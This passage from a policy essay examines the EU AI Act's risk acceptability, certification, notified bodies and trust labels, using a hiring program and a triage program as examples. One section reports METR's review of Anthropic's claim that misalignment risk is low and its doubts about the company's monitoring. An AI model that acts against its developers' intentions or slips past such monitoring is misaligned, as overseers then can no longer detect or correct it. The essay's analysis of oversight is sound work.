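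The risk that the provider judges is also smaller than the risk that applicants face. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If an employer buys the program and then dismisses half its recruiters, the remaining recruiters may not have time to read the borderline applications. The Act also gives employers duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the program, but the provider can judge the program's residual risk acceptable without knowing how well each employer will carry them out.

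### The conflation argument

Laux and colleagues traced the word "acceptable" through the EU's documents and did not find the notion of acceptable risk in the White Paper. The expert group had used the word in the Guidelines, which asked developers to prevent "unacceptable harm" and to check whether a system made "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". In the 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission made acceptability the main dividing line. It would ban practices with unacceptable risks and allow high-risk systems onto the market once their remaining risks were acceptable. A conformity assessment before sale was supposed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", so the proposal treated a trustworthy system as one whose risks are acceptable.

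One objection concerns who decides which risks are acceptable. An engineer can report that the hiring program wrongly turns away 60 people in one group and 40 in the other, but whether faster hiring justifies the 20 extra lost interviews is not an engineering question. The Commission left that judgement largely to developers because they know their systems best. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic and contrast it with one in which laypeople help to assess risks. They draw on political theorists who argue that knowing less about a risk is no reason to have less say over it. This seems right for the hiring tool, since knowing how the program makes mistakes gives the company no special authority over which mistakes applicants should put up with. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group and defended its Guidelines, also criticised the proposal with several colleagues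 for leaving such decisions to firms with a commercial interest in the answer.

Laux and colleagues also object to sorting systems into acceptable and unacceptable risks before anyone has used them. They think an organisation becomes trustworthy over a long period, by repeatedly checking its systems, communicating what it finds and answering for failures. A hiring program might be judged acceptable in January and become unfair by June because employers have started to advertise different jobs.

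Their remaining objection is that the Act may depend on the trust it is meant to create. People may accept a risk because they trust the institutions in charge of it, though research on other technologies has not settled whether they do. If so, a regulator's assurance about hiring tools will reassure only people who already trust the regulator.

This circle can sometimes be broken, because authorities may already have earned people's trust in other areas. Someone who has taken safe medicines all her life may give the EU the benefit of the doubt on software, but the father whom the tax office falsely accused of fraud won't. An official judgement that a risk is acceptable would therefore mostly reassure people who weren't very worried, and do least to reassure those whose distrust the EU most needs to address.

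The word "trustworthy" could also do some harm. Laux and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at discrimination by a person. These results suggest that a woman turned down for a job because of her career break may be slower to complain about a program than about a recruiter. She may be slower still if she hears that the law has made the program trustworthy, though the experiments don't provide evidence for this.

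### What survives in the final law

Laux and colleagues published their article in February 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act. They also limited their analysis to AI in public institutions, though Article 9 applies equally to a program that a bank uses to hire cashiers.

Their objection about who decides what risk is acceptable has held up best. The final Article 9 still requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, without specifying a threshold. The recitals still connect the requirements for high-risk systems with a high level of trustworthiness.

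However, the Act requires more than acceptable risk. Alongside the risk management rules in Article 9, it sets separate requirements for data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. A hiring program with very small risks would still break the law if no recruiter could override it. The critics can answer that providers must take their risk management into account when they meet the other requirements, so the same judgement about acceptability influences all of them. That makes acceptable risk the organising idea of these rules, but not their whole content.

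The objection about timing is weaker than it seems. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout a system's lifecycle, with regular review. The 2021 proposal had similar wording, so Laux and colleagues somewhat understated how far the Commission had already accepted their view. The law still has a yes-or-no test for whether a provider may sell its program. If the provider later finds that the program has become unfair and no longer meets the requirements, it has to correct the program and warn the employers who use it, but it doesn't have to tell the applicants.

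The final AI Act gives applicants rights that the proposal did not. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and authorities, but none for the people subject to a system's decisions. The Act lists "affected persons" among those to whom it applies. They can complain to an authority, and after many kinds of high-risk decision they can ask the deployer to explain AI's role. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, though an ordinary private employer need not. A rejected applicant can use these rights to challenge a decision, but they give her no say in whether the threshold should have been three points or one.

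### Trust by proxy

A defender of the Act can reply that applicants don't need to set thresholds, any more than airline passengers need to inspect engines. Ho and Caals (2024) develop a version of this reply for health care in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*. They argue that nobody has time to investigate everyone they depend on, so people need an environment in which they can trust without investigating. They think the Act is an attempt to build one.

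On their reading, the Act divides the work of deciding whom to trust. Legislators classify the risks, providers test their systems, deployers supervise them, and regulators oversee both providers and deployers. The Act's requirements serve as "proxies of trustworthiness" in place of a direct assessment. A patient can trust a diagnostic program without understanding it if she has good reason to think that these people have done their jobs. Trustworthiness is then a property of the whole arrangement, much as the expert group had intended.

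This reply answers the complaint that experts make the judgements, because experts have to make many of them in any complex society. It doesn't show that the Act's proxies are good ones. Ho and Caals suggest assessing the Act's success by the proxies it defines. But if every provider kept perfect records of a badly chosen threshold, all the proxies would be in place while qualified women were still being denied interviews. So somebody outside the system has to compare the proxies with what happens to people.

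Ho and Caals also give an example that counts against the defence. Visitors may reasonably call a hospital reliable if it has comprehensive, up-to-date procedures, yet not trust it if they doubt that the staff care about patients or will apply the procedures faithfully. The Act can require the procedures, but patients still have to find out whether the staff care and will follow them.

They accept that the usual proxies won't be enough everywhere. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a controlled setting where a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision, they think trust has to come from people working together on something whose risks are still unclear. Few companies may want to take part. Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that participants who act in good faith and follow the agreed plan are protected from administrative fines but not from liability for harm,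 and get little in return beyond guidance.

Another reply is that the rules are worth having whatever they are called. Without Article 9, the software company in the example might never have compared applicants with and without career breaks, and 60 more people with breaks would have lost their interviews. No hiring method is free of error, so any usable law has to allow some risk. Calling that risk "acceptable" at least makes this clear, and lets people ask who accepted it. Laux and colleagues could agree with most of this reply. They call a general law like the Act a first step towards signalling that a particular system is trustworthy, and object to the EU presenting it as more than that.

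The reply assumes that the alternative to the Act is weaker regulation. Michèle Finck, a law professor, questioned this in a 2025 conference speech summarised in *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025). She called the Act "actually deregulatory" because it stops member states from making many AI rules of their own. Whether this leaves applicants worse off depends on what their governments would otherwise have done. An exception in the Act that could matter for employment lets states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

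### Displaced trust and vulnerability

EU laws on digital technology generally try to win trust by preventing bad events, such as data breaches, according to *Beyond digital pessimism*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. But a job applicant might be certain that a hiring program will neither leak her data nor discriminate against her, and still not trust the employer that uses it.

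Mehmet Unver bases a criticism of the Act on this difference in the essay *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (January 2026). Unver counts eight requirements for high-risk systems and 14 obligations for providers and deployers, and argues that the Act treats trust as something these will produce, so that compliance displaces the trust people have in one another and in institutions. Unver calls the result a "trust gap" between the systems that regulation is designed to make people trust and the systems they do trust. Unver expects the Act's success to depend "less on enforcement than on engagement", and wants citizens' panels, public participation in risk assessment, and seats for civil society on the bodies that draw up standards and certificates.

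For the hiring tool, this could mean asking a panel that includes people with career breaks to choose between the one-point and three-point thresholds. That would be a better answer to the objection about who decides than anything in the Act. But Unver offers no evidence that it would increase trust. Most applicants would never hear of the panel, and some would disagree with its choice.

Unver's contrast with other laws is also shaky. Unver thinks the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives trust a more central place because it imposes duties like those of someone managing another person's affairs. But the Digital Services Act imposes these duties through risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports, much the same tools that Unver finds technocratic in the AI Act. Chiara Toscano, another contributor to the volume by Bogucki and colleagues, sees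 such tools more favourably. In her view, they build distrust of powerful firms into the law, and people can trust AI only where the law contains this distrust.

*The value of vulnerability for trustworthy AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, ties trustworthiness to the care received by people who depend on a system. Two job applicants might face the same 6% chance of a wrongful rejection. The first has savings and two other offers, while the second will lose her right to stay in the country if she doesn't find work. A risk assessment can record that the harm to the second would be more severe. Caring about her would also mean noticing that she can't wait three months for an answer to her complaint, and doing something about it.

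The Act goes a little way in this direction. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. The Act could go further, for example by setting deadlines for answering complaints. But a regulator can check whether a company replied within a week much more easily than whether it cared. If the law required care, companies might well certify that they had shown it without doing so.

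In her talk *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI* at the Oxford Internet Institute, Stamboliev (2026) proposed judging AI by how well it protects citizens' interests. On this view, accuracy, safety and lawfulness are necessary but not enough. She drew on Hardin's idea that people are trustworthy when their own interests include the interests of those who trust them. The hiring program does poorly on this test because employers pay for it and applicants don't. An employer with 500 good applications for ten jobs may lose nothing when the program wrongly rejects 20 of them.

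The Act's defenders can also draw on Hardin, who thought that institutions can enforce trustworthiness. If he is right, the much-criticised compliance rules could help make a company trustworthy, provided it expects somebody to apply them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament gave the Digital Omnibus its final approval on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk uses were due to begin. It delayed the duties for listed uses, including hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products by a year to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the delay first among eight changes that companies should prioritise.

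The EU also stopped applying the high-risk duties directly to machinery, leaving it to the separate law on machine safety. For other products, the Commission can limit particular duties where existing safety law protects people at least as well. Employers and providers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn.

Some of the amendments added protections. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, warns that "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary, because nothing already in force was withdrawn and the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amendments also allow employers to process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary,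 to look for bias in a high-risk system, so an employer could check whether the hiring program treats its own applicants fairly.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set out the official case for delay. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment, and this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The argument has some force for Article 9, which requires companies to meet thresholds without specifying them. If the duties had started on time, a careful company might have spent a year on tests that turned out not to meet a later standard. A careless company could have filed some paperwork, knowing that no authority was ready to read it, and invited unwarranted trust by telling the public that its program complied with the law on trustworthy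 AI.

The legislators also wrote that they were not reducing the level of protection. That may be true of the rules once they apply, but an applicant rejected by a hiring program in March 2027 will have less protection than she would have had under the original timetable. Equal-treatment and data protection law still cover her, but to use them she has to suspect that something went wrong. Article 9 would have required the company to look for the problem before she applied.

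The Act as adopted in 2024 exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the delay moves that cut-off along with the duties, companies have 16 more months to sell hiring tools that may never have to meet them. If Finck is right that the Act prevents national rules, job applicants in some countries could spend those months without protection from either the Act or national rules. The delay also favours companies that had done nothing over those that had paid to prepare. It may not solve the problem, because the standards could be late again.

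Because the AI Act aims to make AI trustworthy, its late start is more awkward than a delay to a law with an ordinary aim, such as safer lifts, which would do little more than postpone the benefit. The EU has told people since 2024 that it has a law for trustworthy AI, and few of them are likely to know which parts apply. Someone who assumes that the law already protects her from a badly tested hiring program trusts it on false grounds. The proxies that Ho and Caals describe are also largely missing for now, because no provider yet has to test a hiring program under Article 9 and no authority can fine a provider for failing to do so.

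The delay also casts doubt on the claim that lack of trust holds back uptake. Two-thirds of respondents in the 47-country survey were already using AI regularly by January 2025, before any of the high-risk duties applied. The claim might still hold for high-risk systems, but job applicants, for example, rarely choose whether an employer uses one.

Researchers could still use the extra time to ask job applicants how much they trust hiring tools and to test how fairly those tools treat them. They could then repeat both in 2029 to see whether trust and fairness had changed together. Comparing EU countries with similar countries outside the EU would help separate the law's effect from other changes over the same period.

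## What certificates and seals can show

Once the postponed duties apply, the company that sells the hiring program will have to give it a CE mark, which already appears on toys, kettles and pacemakers sold in the EU. An employer can recognise the mark without knowing about Article 9. Certificates and seals could therefore provide the sign of quality that the European Commission's plan needs, one that people can use without testing anything themselves. But a seal is a good reason for trust only if good systems carry it considerably more often than bad ones, and many seals have not met this condition.

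### When a seal is evidence

Suppose 1,000 diagnostic systems are on sale, half good and half bad, and every maker applies for the same seal. The issuer passes 90% of the good systems, which is 450. If its test is lax and 60% of the bad ones also pass, another 300 get the seal. A hospital that picks a sealed system at random then has a 60% chance of getting a good one, compared with 50% without the seal. If only 10% of the bad systems pass, just 50 of them get the seal, and the hospital's chance rises to 90%.

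Bad makers may be keener than good ones to apply for a voluntary seal because they have no reputation to sell on. If 80% of bad makers apply but only 40% of good ones do, 180 good systems and 240 bad ones get the seal under the lax test. Only 43% of sealed systems are then good, so the hospital would do better to choose at random from all the systems, and better still to choose one without the seal.

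| Test and applicants | Good systems with the seal | Bad systems with the seal | Chance that a sealed system is good | Chance that an unsealed system is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax test, all apply | 450 | 300 | 60% | 20% |
| Strict test, all apply | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| Lax test, bad vendors keener | 180 | 240 | 43% | 55% |
| Strict test, bad vendors keener | 180 | 40 | 82% | 41% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of good systems for every bad one:

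odds that a sealed system is good = odds for all systems × (share of good systems with the seal ÷ share of bad systems with the seal)

In the second row the shares are 90% and 10%, so the seal multiplies the odds by nine. In the third they are 36% and 48%, so the seal multiplies the odds by 0.75. The seal counts in a system's favour only when the first share is larger than the second.

The reliability of a seal also depends on the share of all systems that are good. If only 100 of the 1,000 systems were good and everyone applied, the strict test would seal 90 good systems and 90 bad ones. A buyer choosing a sealed system would then have only an even chance of getting a good one, even though the issuer catches nine bad systems in ten.

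How useful a seal is also depends on what the buyer means by "good". An issuer might check strictly that systems encrypt patients' data. If inaccurate systems encrypt data as well as accurate ones, both are equally likely to pass, and a hospital can't use the seal to judge accuracy.

### The seal that bad websites wanted

Early online shopping offers a parallel to the third row of the table. The American organisation TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. In a 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without these seals. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements,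 and its holders were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

Almost 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine by SiteAdvisor's measure, so someone who relied on the seal would seldom have come to harm, but she would have been safer choosing a site without it. One can fairly object that SiteAdvisor was not measuring what TRUSTe certified, since a site can keep its promises about personal data and still offer a harmful download. That defends TRUSTe's test, but it is a poor defence of the seal, because visitors could easily take a seal with "trust" in its name as a judgement of the whole site.

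In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled the case.

### How the AI Act certifies

A compulsory mark avoids the problem of who applies, because every provider must have one. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and add the CE mark. It must also write technical documentation that includes the system's intended purpose, how the provider developed it, the performance measures and why the provider chose them, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes this documentation as rather comprehensive.

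Who carries out the assessment depends on the system:

- For most of the listed uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider can do the same if it has fully followed the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such assessments.
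- For high-risk products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body.

The CE mark on a hiring program is the provider's own statement that it has obeyed the law. The statement has some value because a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the documentation gives an authority something to check. ALTAI, the expert group's self-assessment list, came with neither fines nor documentation for an authority to check.

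The mark doesn't help an employer choose between two hiring programs, because every hiring program on the legal market must carry it, whether good or bad. It can give people grounds for trust only indirectly, if the requirement to earn it keeps bad programs off the market. When providers do their own assessments, no outsider checks the programs before they go on sale.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make the assessments more uniform. Europe's standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard could describe how to measure it. Without a standard, two companies can test their programs with different methods and thresholds and still add the same mark.

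In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, which was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own common specifications with a similar legal effect.

Under the rule for biometric systems, a lack of standards would lead to more outside checking. If the duties applied while there were still no standards or specifications, makers of face recognition would have to go to a notified body. Once the standards exist, those makers can follow them and assess themselves.

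### Auditors chosen and paid by those they assess

Replacing self-assessment with assessment by a notified body still leaves the assessor dependent on the provider, which pays the fee and can usually choose any notified body. A body that fails many systems will lose customers to a more lenient one. Even without corruption, its staff may give a provider the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases because they hope it will return next year. According to this capture argument, competition between assessors will push the table's share of bad systems that pass from 10% towards 60%.

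The AI Act has several safeguards against this. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and their staff may not help design the systems they assess or sell advice about them. National authorities appoint notified bodies and can restrict or withdraw the appointment, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. A provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse. These two rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

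Under these rules, the company being assessed still pays its assessor. Reputation can keep an assessor honest where buyers look at who issued the stamp, since companies would not pay for one from a body known to pass anything. But under the AI Act, systems assessed by any notified body carry the same CE mark, followed by that body's identification number, and hardly any patients will look the number up.

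An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are hired, paid and checked can affect what they report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists report that these auditors regularly recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

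The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than fairness. Still, the result supports the capture argument's main claim and suggests a fairly cheap remedy that the EU did not adopt.

The French breast implant scandal shows that a notified body can fail without any proof of capture. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system, so the implants carried the CE mark. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the implants or the business records. French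 inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

PIP deceived its assessor as well as its customers. But an assessor that announces its visits and reads only what the company shows it will pass a well-organised fraud as readily as an honest firm. A patient who sued argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not buying enough approved gel. The court decided that notified bodies had no general duty to examine such records or make surprise visits, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. Since then the EU has required unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

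The AI Act gives notified bodies access to a provider's training and test data and lets them run their own tests, which goes well beyond what TÜV Rheinland did. The Act requires regular audits but not unannounced ones. A dishonest provider could submit a careful version of its program and sell a cheaper one, much as PIP did with its gel. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that flawed reasoning behind current methods of technical verification creates loopholes for dishonest developers, resulting in misplaced trust in the verification process.

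### What existing AI seals cover

Companies can already get seals such as the Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. According to *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), a company volunteers a digital service, such as a chatbot, for an audit against 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Outside auditors write a report, and a separate committee of auditing experts checks it. The company has to fix any faults before it gets the label, which lasts three years and involves two further audits in that time.

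This procedure is more serious than TRUSTe's, but the criteria barely address whether an AI system gives correct answers. "Reliability", for example, includes safeguarding the continuity of the service. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed the gap. One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%, and some feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". The interviewees also understood the criteria differently from the people who wrote them. Eleven of the 12 said the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

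ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is the basis for another kind of certificate. An auditor who certifies a company under this standard has examined how the company manages AI, including who is responsible for what and how the company assesses risks. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product. A well-managed company probably makes fewer bad systems, but a hospital that sees the certificate in a brochure for a triage program could easily think someone has tested the program.

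### What labels do to people's trust

Researchers studying AI labels have mostly asked whether the labels raise trust, and they usually do. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same two systems again, this time as certified systems. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Everyone rated the certified systems second, so some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

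de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing different people different versions. Their participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses MyJob, a fictional program that decides who gets an interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a label saying that the program was trustworthy raised trust in its competence by about one point on a seven-point scale, and willingness to use such programs by slightly more.

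In a second experiment, with 232 people, the same simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 2.1 points, and a longer label that named the expert group's seven requirements raised it by 2.6. The simple label's effect was twice as large as in the first experiment, which had an almost identical design, so its exact size means little. The comparison between the two labels is more interesting, because the longer one raised trust more even though it only named the requirements and gave no test results.

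In a third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. That reaction would be sensible in the first two rows of the table, where most unsealed systems are bad, but in the third row it would steer people away from the better half of the market.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a three-level label. A hundred people in Germany and Austria looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic light showing how well the product met the EU's seven criteria. They trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least, and would have paid more for a higher level. They rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow light.

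Pfeuffer takes this as evidence of a bias and calls for compulsory labels with several levels. Such labels have an advantage over a simple seal, whose absence can mean either that the product failed or that its maker never applied. But a middling rating is not clearly a mistake for someone who knows nothing about a product. That depends on how good unlabelled products are, and the products in this study did not exist. Pfeuffer also assigned the colours at random, so the participants' trust followed a light that was unrelated to the quality of any fridge, and they would presumably have followed a deliberately misleading one just as readily.

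Other studies have found weaker effects. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites two studies in which labels had no effect on trust, alongside research on online shops in which they did. It also describes a study in which labels increased trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness but not in those above it. If that holds generally, labels mainly benefit less trustworthy systems. Trust may also depend on who issues the label. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the issuer's credibility was one of the two main influences on trust, although interviewees disagreed on whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves.

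People's stated trust in a labelled system can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Participants saw no label, a plain notice that the chatbot was an AI, or one of two more severe warnings. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small change, and trust in its morals by slightly more. They had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. The experiment tested warnings rather than seals, but it gives reason to doubt that ratings of trust predict reliance.

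The experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer and their colleagues all measured stated trust. They could not measure warranted trust, because no participant used a system that was actually good or bad. The closest to such a test is an experiment with 644 people, described here from *Certified But Imperfect*, an online summary by the software firm OwnYourAI. Participants used either a certified or an uncertified AI system to identify bacterial infestation, and the systems also differed in reliability.

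According to the summary, people initially trusted the certified systems more (3.53 against 3.19) and watched them a little less closely. After they had used the systems, their trust depended mainly on reliability. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one, which reduced their trust. But certification also helped users of unreliable systems follow the correct advice. This suggests that experience can correct the trust created by a misleading seal, provided that users find out when the system is wrong. The nurse in the emergency department does find out, because she eventually learns which of her patients had heart attacks, but a rejected job applicant never learns whether the program was right about her.

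### Systems that change after certification

A certificate applies to the system the assessor examined. Unlike a kettle, which stays the same for years, an AI system may change every week as its provider updates it. Laux and colleagues even call it conceptually futile to label a complex AI system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale.

To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario describes a triage program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. The program has passed its tests and been certified when a respiratory disease breaks out that mainly affects older people. The provider retrains the program every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The program's accuracy stays the same, but doctors find that the explanations no longer help them talk to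 patients' families. They want a new assessment, while the provider insists that this is still the same program that was certified.

Under the Act, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" legally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that retrains its system monthly can continue without a new assessment if it described the retraining in advance and had it assessed.

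The exception for planned changes is sensible, since without it providers would put off useful updates to avoid the cost of certifying them. But it also gives providers a reason to describe their plans as broadly as possible. The provider is also the first to judge whether an unplanned change is substantial, and it saves money by deciding that the change isn't. If the hospital's engineers make a substantial modification, the Act treats the hospital as the provider, and the hospital may not realise this.

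Ferrario proposes a stricter test, under which a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanations, and its overall level of trustworthiness. The provider would calculate that level from how well the system meets the commitments. In the example, the new constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the program is no longer the same unless the provider had planned for them.

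Writing the commitments down would give an auditor something definite to check. The overall level is harder to defend because the test, read literally, would treat an improved program as a different one. A single figure could also stay constant while accuracy fell for women and rose for men. Ferrario offers the idea as a way of thinking about audits and has not tried it as a procedure.

The outbreak had changed the patients before anyone retrained the program, so its test results described people who were no longer typical of those in the waiting room. The Act's definition of modification covers only changes to the system. A certificate can therefore become misleading while the software stays the same, a problem that no definition of modification can solve. The provider must monitor performance after sale, but it depends on hospitals to send back the data.

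Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system. In the example, the provider has sold licences to 12 institutions. If a fault appears at one, the other 11 need to know whether it affects them. For systems that are not part of a regulated product, the Act has no test to determine whether two copies are still the same. After a year of local changes, one certificate could cover 12 programs of different quality.

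Even a seal based on a strict test becomes less reliable if systems deteriorate after passing. In the second row of the table, 450 of the 500 sealed systems were good. If one in five of these deteriorates within a year but keeps its seal, 360 good systems remain, and the chance that a sealed system is good falls from 90% to 72%. Under the AI Act as adopted, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for products.

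### Evaluators inside AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders examine them without issuing a seal. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access to the company much like its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

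OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators inside the company avoid some of the weaknesses of a notified body's work. They can follow a system as it changes, and a company would find it harder to prepare for them than for a scheduled visit. But their position is weaker than that of bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can punish the bank. These evaluators work under agreements that the companies made voluntarily, so a company unhappy with its evaluators might decline to renew their agreement. This creates a version of the capture problem in which evaluators depend on the company for access rather than a fee.

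In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was only a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

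A seal would have left out most of the information in the review. It would have shown only that the system passed, which is the likely result on METR's best guess. A reader of the review also learns that the reassurance might no longer hold as the models improve, which anyone deciding how far to trust the company needs to know.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from the published text, which is an argument for giving outsiders access. But the public has to take METR's word for it. Very few people will read such a review, so most will depend on journalists, regulators and corporate customers to read it for them, as O'Neill recommends for subjects too technical for most of the public.

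### When a seal warrants trust

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give any weight to a seal on a new triage program. First, the seal should state a claim that matters to the hospital, such as that the program recognises heart attacks about equally well in women and men at similar hospitals. "Trustworthy" is too vague, because an issuer could justify it on the basis of good encryption alone.

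The hospital then needs to know how often bad programs get through, which it can't tell from an issuer's overall pass rate. An issuer that passes 82% of its applicants may be lax, or it may be applying the strict test from the table to a pool in which nine in ten programs are good. A regulator could find out by sending issuers programs with known faults, under an invented company name, and publishing how many received the seal. That figure distinguishes the first row of the table from the second.

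Even a strict issuer may attract mainly bad applicants, so someone also has to compare sealed programs with unsealed ones after a year or two in use. Edelman did this for websites using data that a third party had already collected. For triage programs, the hospitals would have to pool their records of missed diagnoses. The comparison also reveals programs that were good when the assessor saw them but later deteriorated.

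Both checks are more convincing if the issuer's income doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat arrangement would suit notified bodies quite well. Providers would pay into a common fund, and an authority would assign the assessors and have some of their work repeated. A public register could show which version of a program the certificate covers, so the hospital can see whether it is running that version.

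If a seal did well on all these counts, the hospital would be right to trust it, and a patient would have good reason to accept the hospital's judgement. The father whom the tax office falsely accused might still want the figures to come from a patients' group that had submitted a few faulty programs of its own as a test.

The AI Act does not require anyone to measure how many bad systems are certified. Providers of hiring programs certify their own products, so there is no separate issuer to test. An authority would instead have to obtain programs that already carry the CE mark and check how many of them should not have it.

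## What liability rules add

A regulator may never find out that a triage program should not have carried its CE mark. A patient injured by the program has more reason to investigate, and liability rules determine whether she can make the manufacturer pay. A manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries may take more care, which would benefit even patients who don't know about the rules.

### A support for trust or a substitute

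On one view, liability supports trust because it gives producers a reason to prevent harm and lets victims expect compensation when prevention fails. If institutions can enforce trustworthiness, as Hardin thought, a patient who knows that a manufacturer must pay for its mistakes has reason to expect it to take more care.

On the other view, liability replaces trust. A patient who can count on the courts to sanction a manufacturer doesn't need to judge the manufacturer's character, because she is relying on the sanctions instead.

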